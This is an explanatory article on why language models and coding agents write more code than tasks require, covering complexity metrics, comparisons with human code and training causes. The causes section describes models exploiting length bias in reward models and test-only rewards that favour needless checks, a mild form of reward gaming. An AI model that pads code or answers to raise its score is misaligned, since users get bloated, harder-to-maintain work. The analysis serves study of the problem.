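# Why Language Models Write More Code Than a Task Needs, and Whether Refactoring Guidance Corrects It

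## What counts as unnecessary code and how it is measured

Large language models now write a large share of new software. Their code often passes its tests but has more lines, branches and layers than the task needs. Programmers have long complained of the same fault in each other's work, mostly because of its cost. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo point out in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) that most of a program's lifetime cost comes after it is first written, when other people have to read, test, fix and extend it.

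Coding agents now write much of the code. A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it read and edit files and run commands, so it can find the relevant part of a project, make a requested change and run the tests. Developers usually fix working code that has grown clumsy by refactoring it. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines refactoring as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify without changing its observable behaviour. Fowler objects to people using the word for any sort of tidying. A clean-up that removes a feature or changes how the code handles an edge case doesn't meet the definition, even if the change is welcome.

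A small case from ordinary work gives an idea of what the excess looks like. The programmer behind the blog Entropic Thoughts described it in *LLMs and almost good code*. The job was a routine change that mostly mirrored features the project already had, and a frontier model produced it in just over 200 lines. Twenty-four of those lines formed a function that takes any text a user supplies and makes it safe to put in an HTTP header, one of the labelled fields that travel with a web request or response. The function throws away unprintable characters, swaps slashes for underscores, and then replaces most of the remaining special characters with a percent sign and a two-digit hexadecimal code. Since the codes need two digits, the model added a helper to put a zero in front of any code that has only one. The original is in Haskell; in Python the helper would look like this:

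```python
def pad_hex(digits):
    if len(digits) < 2:
        return "0" + digits
    return digits
```

The helper never pads anything, because only values below 16 have one-digit codes and the function's first step has already discarded every character below 32. The programmer had thought the function a bit too complicated, but accepted it after confirming that the tests covered the edge cases. It then failed the project's automatic checks, which require the tests to run every statement at least once, because no test could reach the line that adds the zero.

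Deleting that line would have left the encoding step correct only because of a filter elsewhere in the function, and a later edit to the filter could have broken the encoding without warning. So the programmer rewrote the whole function around a URL encoder from an existing library, which made it 15 lines shorter.

The fifteen lines saved are about 8% of the change. The programmer now guesses that the best models, on easy tasks, write code that is maybe 10% more complicated than necessary. This is one person's guess from one function, and the 8% is better read as a minimum for that particular change, because the savings all came from 24 lines and nobody tried to shorten the rest. The shorter function uses URL encoding, which encodes some characters that the standard for such header values allows unencoded, so the model's version was better in that respect. Strictly speaking, the rewrite was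 not a refactoring, because its output differs for some inputs.

A code smell is a recognisable pattern, such as duplication or a very long function, that suggests the code will be hard to maintain. Kent Beck coined the phrase, and Bergmann (2026), in *Code smells, explained*, stresses that a smell is a warning sign, not a bug. C2 Wiki's *Code Smell* adds that a good idiom can count as a smell merely because people often misuse it. Over-engineering means adding abstractions, options or safeguards that the task does not call for. The padding helper is a mild case because it guards against an input that cannot occur.

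### What the problem requires and what the solution adds

Calling code unnecessary requires some idea of what is necessary. The standard distinction comes from *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), which divides the difficulties of software into essence, which is inherent in the thing being built, and accidents, which arise in producing it but are not inherent in it. *Out of the Tar Pit* (Moseley and Marks, 2006) turned this into two definitions that programmers still use. Essential complexity is part of the problem as its users see it, and accidental complexity is everything else, including the complexity that comes from working with a slow machine or an awkward language.

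In the header example, unsafe characters are part of the problem, so any correct solution must handle them. If a library already has a suitable encoder, writing one by hand adds code that the problem doesn't require.

ACCU's *Reasoning about Complexity* models a solution as a graph, adds up the complexity of its nodes and links, and labels as accidental whatever has no counterpart in the problem, but acknowledges that there is no good measure of accidental complexity yet. In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, Luu goes further and argues that nobody can put a bound on accidental complexity without predicting how programmers will use future computing power and storage. That objection is a problem for Brooks's forecast of how much productivity could ever improve, but much less of one for comparing two working solutions that exist today, which is all that is needed to judge whether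 code is excessive.

Raw counts of code smells are not an adequate substitute, because they reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the model's tendencies. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) compares four models with a human baseline and estimates each task's complexity from the cyclomatic complexity (a count of decision points) of a reference solution. Smells increased with task complexity in the human code and in every model's code, with correlations above 0.9 in each case.

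Researchers get round this by measuring how much larger the model's solution is than a human solution to the same task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, do this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and find that agents' patches are consistently longer than the human reference patches. The method is sound but limited, because a human patch is only one acceptable answer and may not be the shortest. If the project in the header example had lacked its coverage check, the 24-line function would have shipped, and a later researcher might have used it as the reference.

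### Lines, repeats and branches

The crudest measure is the number of lines. It is easy to compute, works in every programming language, and fits the complaint that code is too long. But lines differ greatly in what they contain. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, made this point in criticizing companies that limited their modules to 50 lines or two pages. A 50-line program could consist of 25 consecutive "if" statements. Each one doubles the number of routes through the program, so there would be 2²⁵ routes, or about 33.5 million, and testers would probably only ever try a small fraction of them. A programmer can also improve the score by squeezing three clear lines into one obscure line.

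The next measure is duplication. It relies on the long-standing practice, noted by Brooks, of making similar parts of a program into one subroutine. A detector searches the code for passages that match exactly or differ only in variable names, and reports the share of lines involved. It works well on copied code but badly on code that does the same job in different words. The main fault in the header example was this second kind of duplication. The model had in effect written a second URL encoder, but none of its lines matched anything in the project, and the first encoder was in a library that a detector would not normally search.

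Cyclomatic complexity is McCabe's own proposal and still the most common measure of branching. He draws a program as a graph, in which each node is a block of code that runs straight through and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. For a graph with *e* edges and *n* nodes, the complexity is

*v* = *e* − *n* + 2,

which equals the number of linearly independent paths: the smallest set of routes from which one can build all the others. The padding helper has four nodes (the test, the two outcomes and the exit) and four edges, so *v* = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. McCabe also proved a shortcut that makes the drawing unnecessary, since for structured code the answer is always the number of decisions plus one. The helper contains one "if", and one plus one is two.

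The same shortcut works for the whole header function. The model's version has three "if" expressions and scores 4. McCabe preferred to count each condition inside a compound test separately, because "if A and B" is two decisions, and on that count it scores 7. The shorter version has no "if" at all and scores 1. The score drops much more than the number of lines does, partly because the decisions about which characters to encode have moved into the library, where this count leaves them out.

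McCabe recommended an upper limit of 10 per module, which he called reasonable "but not magical", with an exception for long lists of simple cases. His evidence was modest. Members of one project gave him 24 Fortran subroutines from a real-time graphics system, chosen because they were troublesome. His ranking of them by complexity came close to the project's own ranking by reliability. Adding or removing ordinary statements does not change the score, so a thousand lines of pointless straight-line code still score 1. A dead branch also counts as much as a live one, so the padding test adds one to the total although it can only go one way. A University of Auckland note, *The 'Linearly Independent Paths' Metric for Java*, drops the traditional name on the ground that the number counts paths and does not measure complexity.

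SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to address this problem. In *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, Campbell explains the measure with two short functions. The first adds up prime numbers using a loop inside a loop, with a test inside both and a jump back to the outer loop. The second looks up a word for a number in a list of three cases. Campbell gives both a cyclomatic complexity of 4, though almost anyone would find the second easier to read. (By McCabe's own rule the second scores 3, because the default case tests nothing; tools differ on such details.) Cognitive complexity adds a point for each break in the straight flow of the code and another for each level of nesting around it, but counts a whole list of cases as a single point. The prime function scores 7, with 1 for the outer loop, 2 for the inner loop, 3 for the test and 1 for the jump,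 while the word function scores 1.

SonarSource's first evidence for Cognitive Complexity was that developers on 22 open-source projects mostly fixed the code it flagged. This suggests that developers accept the metric, but not that it tracks what people find hard. In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) ran a better test, correlating the metric with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 code snippets from ten earlier studies. Higher scores went with longer reading times and worse ratings for clarity, but results were mixed on whether readers understood the code correctly. That is still a better record than most metrics have. An earlier study by Scalabrino and colleagues, which the 2020 paper discusses, tried 121 measures, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, and found none that tracked understandability, although a reanalysis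 of the same data found a small correlation for code features.

Complexity metrics also overlap heavily with code length. Longer functions have more branches, so a high complexity score may mostly reflect length. Improta and colleagues compared 787,562 pairs of functions, each with one written by a person and one by a model, and found that complexity metrics carried little signal after controlling for size. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) similarly finds that 42 of the 52 metrics it tests add nothing beyond code size for programs that call a language model while they run. When a study reports length and cyclomatic complexity as separate findings, they may well be the same finding.

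Composite scores have the same problem. The best known, the Maintainability Index, combines lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume. Halstead volume is *N* × log₂ *n*, where *N* is the total number of operators and operands in the code and *n* is the number of different ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, describes one study in which the index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions. Some systems in that study also scored well on the index, but their code failed more tests after the requirements changed. Maintainability is roughly the ability to cope with such changes. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, uses its own scores: verbosity, which builds on duplication, and structural erosion, which builds on complex functions.

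Some researchers ask a second language model to grade readability instead of counting. Kadam's review gives little reason to trust these grades on their own. On one benchmark, their correlation with human ratings was 0.25 for Java, below the 0.31 of an older statistical model, and 0.02 for Python. In another study, every judge model changed its scores after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments.

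### The objection that simplicity is not in the code

Alvarez Vecino (2026), in *Why LLMs can't make your code simpler*, argues that no metric could fix these faults, because the facts that make one design simpler than another lie outside the program text. In an invented example, a program sends text to models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Preparing the message and retrying after a failure work the same way for both, and only the call in the middle differs. One design has a separate client class for each company and repeats the shared steps in both. The other merges them into one class that checks which company it is calling.

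| | Two clients | One merged client |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10 | 6 |
| Lines that occur twice | 3 | 0 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, summed over functions | 2 | 3 |
| Work to drop one company | delete a class | edit the branch and the constructor |

The merged version is shorter and repeats nothing, and Alvarez Vecino notes that it also scores better on Halstead volume and the Maintainability Index. Its cyclomatic complexity is slightly higher because merging adds a branch. But if the team will very likely stop supporting Anthropic next month, Alvarez Vecino would keep the classes separate, so that removing support only requires deleting a file. Which version is better therefore depends on a plan that appears in neither version of the code.

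The example draws on Naur's argument in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are by-products. Naur took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in whose sense a person who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece handles and why it is written as it is, and can tell how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought this last ability could not, even in principle, be reduced to rules, just as people cannot write down criteria for recognising a face.

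Naur's best evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. One group wrote the compiler and a second group set out to extend it, with the full annotated code, extensive design notes and advice from the first group. Several times the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the design and discussed at length in the documentation. The first group spotted these cases at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years later the original structure was still visible but, in Naur's account, the additions had made it useless. Coding agents are in roughly the second group's position, but they usually can't ask the original programmers for advice.

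For Naur, it follows that calling a program simple means comparing it with other programs that someone might have written to do the same thing, and those alternatives exist only in the minds of people who understand the problem. He was also sceptical of flexibility that programmers build in before it is needed, a common form of over-engineering. Somebody has to design, implement, test and describe each such option, and whether it is ever useful depends entirely on future events.

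Alvarez Vecino adds a real case from Answer.AI, where he works. The company had replaced monthly subscriptions with a simpler system that charges a customer's saved card when their credit runs low. After launch, the team found that Indian cards do not allow this kind of automatic charge. A frontier model they consulted proposed restoring the subscription service they had just removed, either entirely or alongside the new system. The team instead asked Indian customers to top up by hand. The shortest solution was to give up the requirement that these customers be charged automatically, which the team could not have discovered by measuring the code. Alvarez Vecino grants that a company more concerned about sales in India could reasonably have chosen otherwise.

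The objection has force, but Naur draws a sweeping conclusion from two cases that he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. Some of the missing knowledge can also be put into words. An agent that reads "We will probably drop Anthropic next month" can take that into account. Alvarez Vecino accepts that such context may improve a model's choices, but doubts that it can ever convey all of a team's judgement.

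Much unnecessary code can be identified without judgement. The zero-padding line can never run, whatever the company's plans are, and a mechanical check found it after a competent programmer had read and accepted the function. Static analyzers, which inspect code without running it, find other leftovers of this sort, and Improta and colleagues report that unused parameters are among the patterns that recur in model-written code. Duplication is nearly as easy to establish, because it only requires checking whether two passages match. A detector would be right to report the three repeated lines in the two clients, but whether to merge them depends on next month's plans. The programmer had to choose how to remove even the dead line in the header function.

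## How code written by models compares with code written by people

Whether models write more code than people depends on the task. When agents fix bugs in existing projects, their changes tend to be longer than people's fixes for the same bugs. When models write a single function from a short description, the result has usually been shorter than the human version, often about half as long. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the human code did very different things in each case.

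### Bug fixes in existing projects

Fixing a reported bug is close to what people use coding agents for every day. Wang and colleagues took agents' fixes from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and kept only those that passed the tests. They removed new files, changes to tests and anything that was not Python from both the agent's patch and the human one. They then calculated a "bloat ratio" by dividing the length of the agent's patch, in characters, by the length of the human patch. A 700-character agent patch and a 400-character human patch, for example, give a ratio of 1.75.

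The average ratio was high for every model and had little to do with how many bugs the model could fix. Newer models tended to have higher ratios. However, averaging ratios exaggerates the excess. An agent that writes one patch at twice the human length and another at half the human length has an average ratio of 1.25, even though it overshoots as often as it undershoots. Wang and colleagues also found that over 15% of each model's successful patches were more than 1.5 times as long as the human version. That is too many to be a few outliers, but most patches could still be near human length.

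To find out what the extra length consisted of, they showed each longer patch, with the bug report and the human patch, to two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These judge models chose from five reasons and could give several for one patch.

| Reason | What counts | Share of longer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | The same fix in more code, for example by ignoring a function the project already has | about 60% |
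| Scope creep | Changes nobody asked for, such as reformatting or extra features | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code | Checks and error handling for cases the human patch trusts will not occur | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Comments that explain obvious code or describe the change | 20–30% |
| Overengineered | New classes, layers, options or generality that the fix does not need | about 10% |

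The judges called about one in ten of the longer patches overengineered, which is a smaller share of all patches. They used that label only for architecture. Many programmers would also call needless safeguards overengineering, but the judges labeled those as defensive code. Together, the two labels covered between 20% and 40% of the longer patches, depending on how often they overlapped. The header function from Entropic Thoughts would probably count as verbose, because it didn't use an existing encoder, and as defensive, because of the padding helper.

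The judges' instructions favoured the human patch. They described it as minimal and optimal, and required at least one reason for every longer patch. If an agent added a sensible check that the human programmer had forgotten, the judges had no way to record it. The two patches also often behaved slightly differently. When Wang and colleagues used the same two models to compare behaviour, both identified at least one functional difference in 57% of the successful patches. Around a fifth of patches lacked something that the human patch did. Some of the extra length therefore comes from extra behaviour that the tests didn't check.

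The study probably understates the excess for two other reasons. Removing new files excluded throwaway scripts, but it also excluded any new module that an agent created, which is an obvious place for over-engineering. The human fixes are also public. According to Kadam, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because it "is increasingly contaminated", meaning that models may have been trained on the answers. A model that has partly memorized the human patch should write a patch closer to its length, yet the agents' patches were still longer.

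### Single functions written from a description

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, made a far larger comparison and got the opposite result. They collected 507,044 Python and Java functions from open-source projects. Each had a docstring, a comment that describes what the function does, usually in a sentence or two. ChatGPT (the 2023 version, gpt-3.5-turbo), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder then wrote their own versions from the docstrings.

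The human Python functions averaged 12.7 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 4.0, while the models' averages ranged from 4.5 to 6.9 lines and from 1.8 to 2.5 in complexity. In Java, the human functions averaged 13.4 lines and a complexity of 3.5, compared with 6.1 to 8.4 lines and 1.8 to 2.4 in complexity for the models. In their follow-up, Improta and colleagues added 280,518 C functions and found the widest gap there, with an average of 26.4 lines for people and 11.4 for the average model. They also report an average of 7.2 lines for Qwen on the same Python functions, compared with 4.5 in the first paper. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but the human average is higher than every model's in every language in both papers.

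Improta and colleagues think these models' code looks lean probably because it leaves out error handling, edge cases, configuration and input checks. A docstring rarely mentions any of these.

The analyzer warnings fit that explanation. By far the most common warning for Qwen's Python code was the unused argument, an input that the function accepts and then ignores. Qwen's code drew 213,264 of these warnings, and DeepSeek's drew 111,703. The prompts for these two models included the human function's first line, which lists its inputs, so the unused arguments were not surplus code added by the models. If a person's function needed an input and the model's version ignores it, the model's version probably does less.

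Some of the extra code was unnecessary. DeepSeek's Python code triggered 64,279 warnings about classes with too few methods to be worth having, although the task was to write one function. Its Java code contained 37,986 print statements of the kind programmers use while debugging. Code written by people had clutter too, including 22,619 unnecessary "else" clauses after return statements in Python.

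Nobody ran this code, because most functions can't run once they are cut out of their projects. The averages therefore include functions that don't work. About 7% of DeepSeek's Python outputs and 15% of its Java outputs were empty or not valid code. The models are also old. Improta and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the most error-prone tasks and found defects in about two thirds of its solutions, but that doesn't show whether newer models still write less code than people.

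Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, excluded broken code by comparing only solutions that passed their tests. They gave seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, about a thousand Python exercises that came with reference solutions. They report the comparison for HumanEval+, 164 short problems in the style of job interviews. The models' correct solutions usually had fewer lines than the reference solutions but slightly higher cyclomatic complexity. Claude 3's solutions were the exception, with fewer lines and lower complexity, probably because it called library functions where other models wrote out the logic.

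Code that is both shorter and more complicated may sound odd, but it is easy to produce. Here are two invented functions that count the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def count_positive(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
            total += 1
    return total

def count_positive_short(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(1 for n in numbers if n > 0)
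```

The first has six lines and a complexity of 3, counting one for the loop, one for the test and one that is always added. The second has only four lines because its loop is written on a single line, but its complexity is 4 because it keeps both decisions and adds a check for an empty list. That check is unnecessary, because the sum over an empty list is already zero. Someone who measured only lines would prefer the second version and miss the unnecessary check.

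The comparison also depends on the programming language. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark covering several languages, finds model code simpler than the reference solutions in all of them except Python. SWE-bench Verified and Dou and colleagues' exercises also use Python, so some of the excess in those studies may not appear in other languages.

### Code smells, and differences between models

Studies that count code smells instead of lines also have conflicting results. *Code Quality of Open-Source LLM* (Dong, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, compares 378 human reference solutions with 5,670 Python solutions from three small open models (Phi-3-mini, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder). Each human solution has fifteen model-written counterparts, one for every combination of model and prompting style. Code analyzers reported an average of 1.77 smells per sample in the model code and 4.27 in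 the human code.

On these figures the model code had fewer smells but was hardly better, because its smells were often more serious. Smells in human code were mostly breaches of style rules, while those in model code were often structural errors, such as using an undefined variable or giving a variable the same name as an imported module. A style breach doesn't affect how a program runs, but an undefined variable will usually crash it. Dong points out that some of these errors occurred because the model's code relied on the surrounding project to define the missing name.

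According to Kadam's review, *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* found more smells in Java code from all four models than in professionally written solutions, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. The contrast with Dong's thesis may be partly due to the human code used for comparison, because professional solutions set a higher standard than Dong's reference solutions, which average over four smells each.

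*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025), from the company behind the SonarQube analyzer, compares five models on the same 4,442 Java tasks. It has no human baseline, but it shows how much the models differ from one another. The per-task figures and dead-code counts below follow from the paper's totals.

| Model | Lines per task | Functions per task | Tests passed | Issues per 1,000 lines | Findings of dead, unused or redundant code |
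|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83 | 10.4 | 77% | 19.5 | about 990 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65 | 6.2 | 72% | 22.8 | about 1,060 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 5.5 | 70% | 26.1 | about 1,300 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 44 | 5.1 | 61% | 26.2 | about 1,610 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 27 | 1.9 | 60% | 32.5 | about 1,530 |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three times as many lines as OpenCoder-8B did for the same tasks, so a claim about the length of AI code means little unless it names the model. OpenCoder-8B failed 40% of the tests, so some of its brevity must come from solutions that don't work. But Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote 29% more lines than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its test pass rate was less than five percentage points higher.

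Claude Sonnet 4 had the least dead code of the models compared, and very little of its extra length came from it. It split its solutions into many more functions, which were short, averaging about eight lines. There is no human solution to the same tasks for comparison, so we can't tell whether ten functions were good structure or too many layers.

Which model looks worst also depends on the denominator. Claude Sonnet 4 had the most issues per task (1.6, against 0.9 for OpenCoder) but the fewest per thousand lines. Sabra and colleagues also report "issues per passing task", on which Claude Sonnet 4 again does worst. Their figures show that this metric divides all of a model's issues, including those in failed solutions, by the estimated number of tasks the model passed, so it does not measure the quality of the working code.

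### Why the comparisons disagree

| Study | Task | Models | Working code only? | Model code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Bug fixes in Python projects | Models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard | Yes | Longer |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Python and Java functions from docstrings | gpt-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder | No | About half as long, with fewer branches |
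| Dou and colleagues | Short Python exercises | Seven models from 2023 and 2024 | Yes | Shorter, with slightly more branches |
| Dong | Python benchmark tasks | Phi-3-mini, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder | No | Fewer smells, of more serious kinds |

Most of the conflict over length comes from the human baseline. The functions that Cotroneo and colleagues collected came from real projects, many of them mature, and had picked up features and special cases missing from their docstrings. A person writing one of these functions from the docstring alone would probably produce something short too. A human bug fix, by contrast, is a lean baseline because it changes working software to fix one reported problem.

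Larger tasks also give a model more room to add code. A model filling in one function has little opportunity to add anything beyond it, while an agent with a whole project open can reformat a file, handle an extra case or build a new class. The judges in Wang and colleagues' study found scope creep in at least half of the longer patches. The age of the models probably matters too. The docstring studies used models almost exclusively from 2023 and 2024, and both the SWE-bench patches and the two Claude models in the Sonar study suggest that newer models write more.

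The bug-fix study most closely matches the use of an agent on an existing codebase. It shows that models do write excess code, mostly through wordiness and unrequested changes, and add needless architecture in a minority of cases.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

None of these comparisons follows the code after someone has accepted it. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied how whole projects changed after their developers began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They found 806 open-source repositories that had added a Cursor rules file, a text file of standing instructions for the agent, and treated the file's date as the adoption date. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. For comparison, they picked 1,380 repositories in the same programming languages, with similar recent activity but no such file.

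They used a method called difference-in-differences. They fitted a statistical model of how each repository develops over time, using only the months without Cursor. They then predicted how each adopter would have developed without Cursor and compared the prediction with what happened. The method assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison group. The two groups showed similar trends before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but can't prove it.

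Lines added per month rose by 28.6% on average, but nearly all of the increase came in the first two months. Analyzer warnings rose by 30.3% and cognitive complexity by 41.6%, and both were still higher six months after adoption. The share of duplicated lines did not change by a statistically significant amount.

The 41.6% increase refers to the total complexity of a codebase, not to how convoluted the new code was. A project that grows faster accumulates more complexity and more warnings even if its code is as good as before. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model of how codebase size, complexity and output affect one another from month to month. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 16% based on the standard error. The 9% is the better estimate of how much more complicated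 the code became for its size.

He and colleagues conclude that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex than human code. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because many developers in the comparison group were probably using GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace in the repository. The study therefore compares Cursor with the ordinary practice of the time, and the gap may be smaller than it would be against purely human work. However, the rises were larger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

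Higher complexity and more warnings in one month also led to less new code in the next, which may help explain why the early increase in output didn't last. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, so companies that review every change might do better.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The models in most of these studies are now well behind the best available. *Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Own Code*, by DrMBL, is a summary written at the time of a June 4, 2026 report in which Anthropic, Claude's developer, compared the quality of Claude's code with that of human code. Anthropic judged quality by whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it. Many of its staff believed that Claude's code had been worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and was now "roughly at parity". Anthropic expected Claude's code to become better than human code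 within the year, but admitted that its staff did not all agree.

This is the opinion of people who work with Claude all day, so they are well placed to notice an improvement, but their employer also sells Claude. They were presumably judging code that engineers at Anthropic had asked for, directed and often corrected, so code from an agent working alone may not reach parity with code written by people. Even code that does may contain more than the task needs, since people over-engineer too.

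Other recent evidence is mixed. In Kadam's tests of thirteen current models, the more capable models wrote more maintainable code. But in SlopCodeBench, which Kadam also cites, code that agents had repeatedly extended was 2.3 times as verbose, by that benchmark's measure, as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories.

Tests alone no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Kadam gives the top score on SWE-bench Verified as 97% at the start of September 2026. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to set a harder standard, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) state as a question in *Introducing FrontierCode*: "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and the maintainer decides whether to accept it.

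Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a test in which an agent works without help on one reported issue in a real open-source project. Hidden tests and a marking scheme written by a maintainer then determine the patch's score. The scheme covers whether the patch behaves correctly, breaks anything that worked before, builds cleanly, follows good style, and respects the project's conventions. A patch can lose marks for a bug as well as for a needless layer of code, so a low score is not a measure of excess code.

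## Why models write more than the task needs

Researchers and programmers have proposed five main causes for the excess code. Four concern training: the code a model is trained on, the human ratings that shape its answers, the tests that score its programs, and a detail in the arithmetic of a popular training algorithm. The fifth is that a model usually has little information about the project it is working on. Researchers have studied the first and fifth causes in experiments on code. The evidence on human ratings and the algorithm comes from prose and mathematics, so applying it to code is an inference.

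### Patterns copied from existing code

A language model first learns to program by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of existing code. Suppose a payments company has an outage, and its programmers then wrap every network call in code that retries three times, logs each failure and falls back to a second server. The wrapper ends up in the training data, but the outage that justified it is recorded only in an internal report. A model trained on thousands of such wrappers may add one to a script that its user will run once.

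Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, tested whether models copy faults in this way. They collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions and checked them with Semgrep, a static analyzer, which flagged 4.98% of them. They trained one copy of a small DeepSeek-Coder model on all the functions and another on only those without warnings or syntax errors. They then had both copies write code for the same set of 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions but only 2.16% of the second's, and the two were about equally good at writing correct code.

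This is a controlled experiment on code, and it shows that models pick up specific bad patterns from their examples. It doesn't show that they pick up excess. Of Semgrep's 686 rules, 582 concern security and only 16 concern maintainability, and the experiment did not measure whether the second copy wrote less. Some faults also survived the cleaning, probably because both copies started from a model that had already learned from two trillion tokens, most of them code. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

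*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* also attributes code smells in model code to training data, because they correlate strongly with those in human code. This is weaker evidence, since task difficulty alone would make the two correlate. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviews 114 papers on how faults in training data relate to faults in generated code, and lists controlled experiments that trace a fault to its cause as an open need.

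Imitation also leaves much of the variation between models unexplained. The five models in the Sonar study wrote very different amounts of code for the same tasks, though they were presumably trained on much the same public code. Some of that difference probably comes from later stages of training.

### Human ratings that favour longer answers

After this first stage, developers usually train a model on human preferences, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *R* so that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B is

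*P*(A over B) = exp(*R*(A)) / (exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))).

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the formula gives a 73% chance that raters prefer A. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. If raters even slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length itself, and the language model can raise its score by writing more.

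In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in scores came from length. They trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences and grouped its answers into 20-token length ranges. A rise in scores within a group can't be due to length. The rest of the improvement comes from answers moving into the longer groups, which score higher.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

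*R*\* = 1 − |length / *L* − 1|,

where *L* is a target. With a target of 250 tokens, a 200-token answer earns 0.8 and a 250-token answer earns 1, whatever the answers contain. The win rates below show how often a panel of OpenAI models preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training.

| Type of question | Source of preferences | Average tokens before and after ordinary training | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, length formula |
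|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | Human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | Upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue (RLCD) | Generated by a model | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward model on all three. On the general questions, its answers averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary training produced. Much of the length that ordinary training added there therefore did almost nothing to improve the judges' ratings, even though the judges may favour long answers.

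The bias was also hard to remove. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the general questions so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the model then predicted the raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than chance.

None of this work measured code. The closest evidence comes from the technical questions, where length explained a little under half of the gain. Those answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had little room to grow. They also mix code with explanation, so a model can lengthen them by explaining more without changing the code. Preference training is a plausible cause of wordy code, but the evidence comes from a 2023 experiment on prose, with a model far smaller than those in today's coding agents.

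### Tests that put no price on extra code

For programming problems, developers can replace the reward model with tests. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. A five-line solution and a fifty-line solution that both pass get the same reward, so training does not favor the shorter one.

A reward based only on whether programs pass may even train the model to write longer ones. In an invented example, adding a safety check to 1,000 programs makes five failing programs pass and one passing program fail. The total reward rises by 4, so training encourages the habit, although the check made no difference to the other 994 programs. If each check reduced the reward by 0.01, the 1,000 checks would reduce it by 10, and training would no longer encourage the habit.

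Missed edge cases are common enough that a model could plausibly learn to add checks everywhere. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) asked 21 people to examine how six reasoning models worked through 100 programming tasks. The most frequent problem, at 32%, was reasoning that missed edge cases. Adding checks everywhere would avoid some of those failures, but many of the checks would do nothing.

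There is also evidence that passing more tests doesn't make code cleaner. Kadam cites a preprint from Sonar that found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. We would expect this if training rewarded only passing tests, but it doesn't show that test rewards cause the excess code. To test that directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same problems, penalize only one for extra code, and compare what they write. Outsiders also rarely know exactly what the leading companies reward in training.

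### The length term in GRPO

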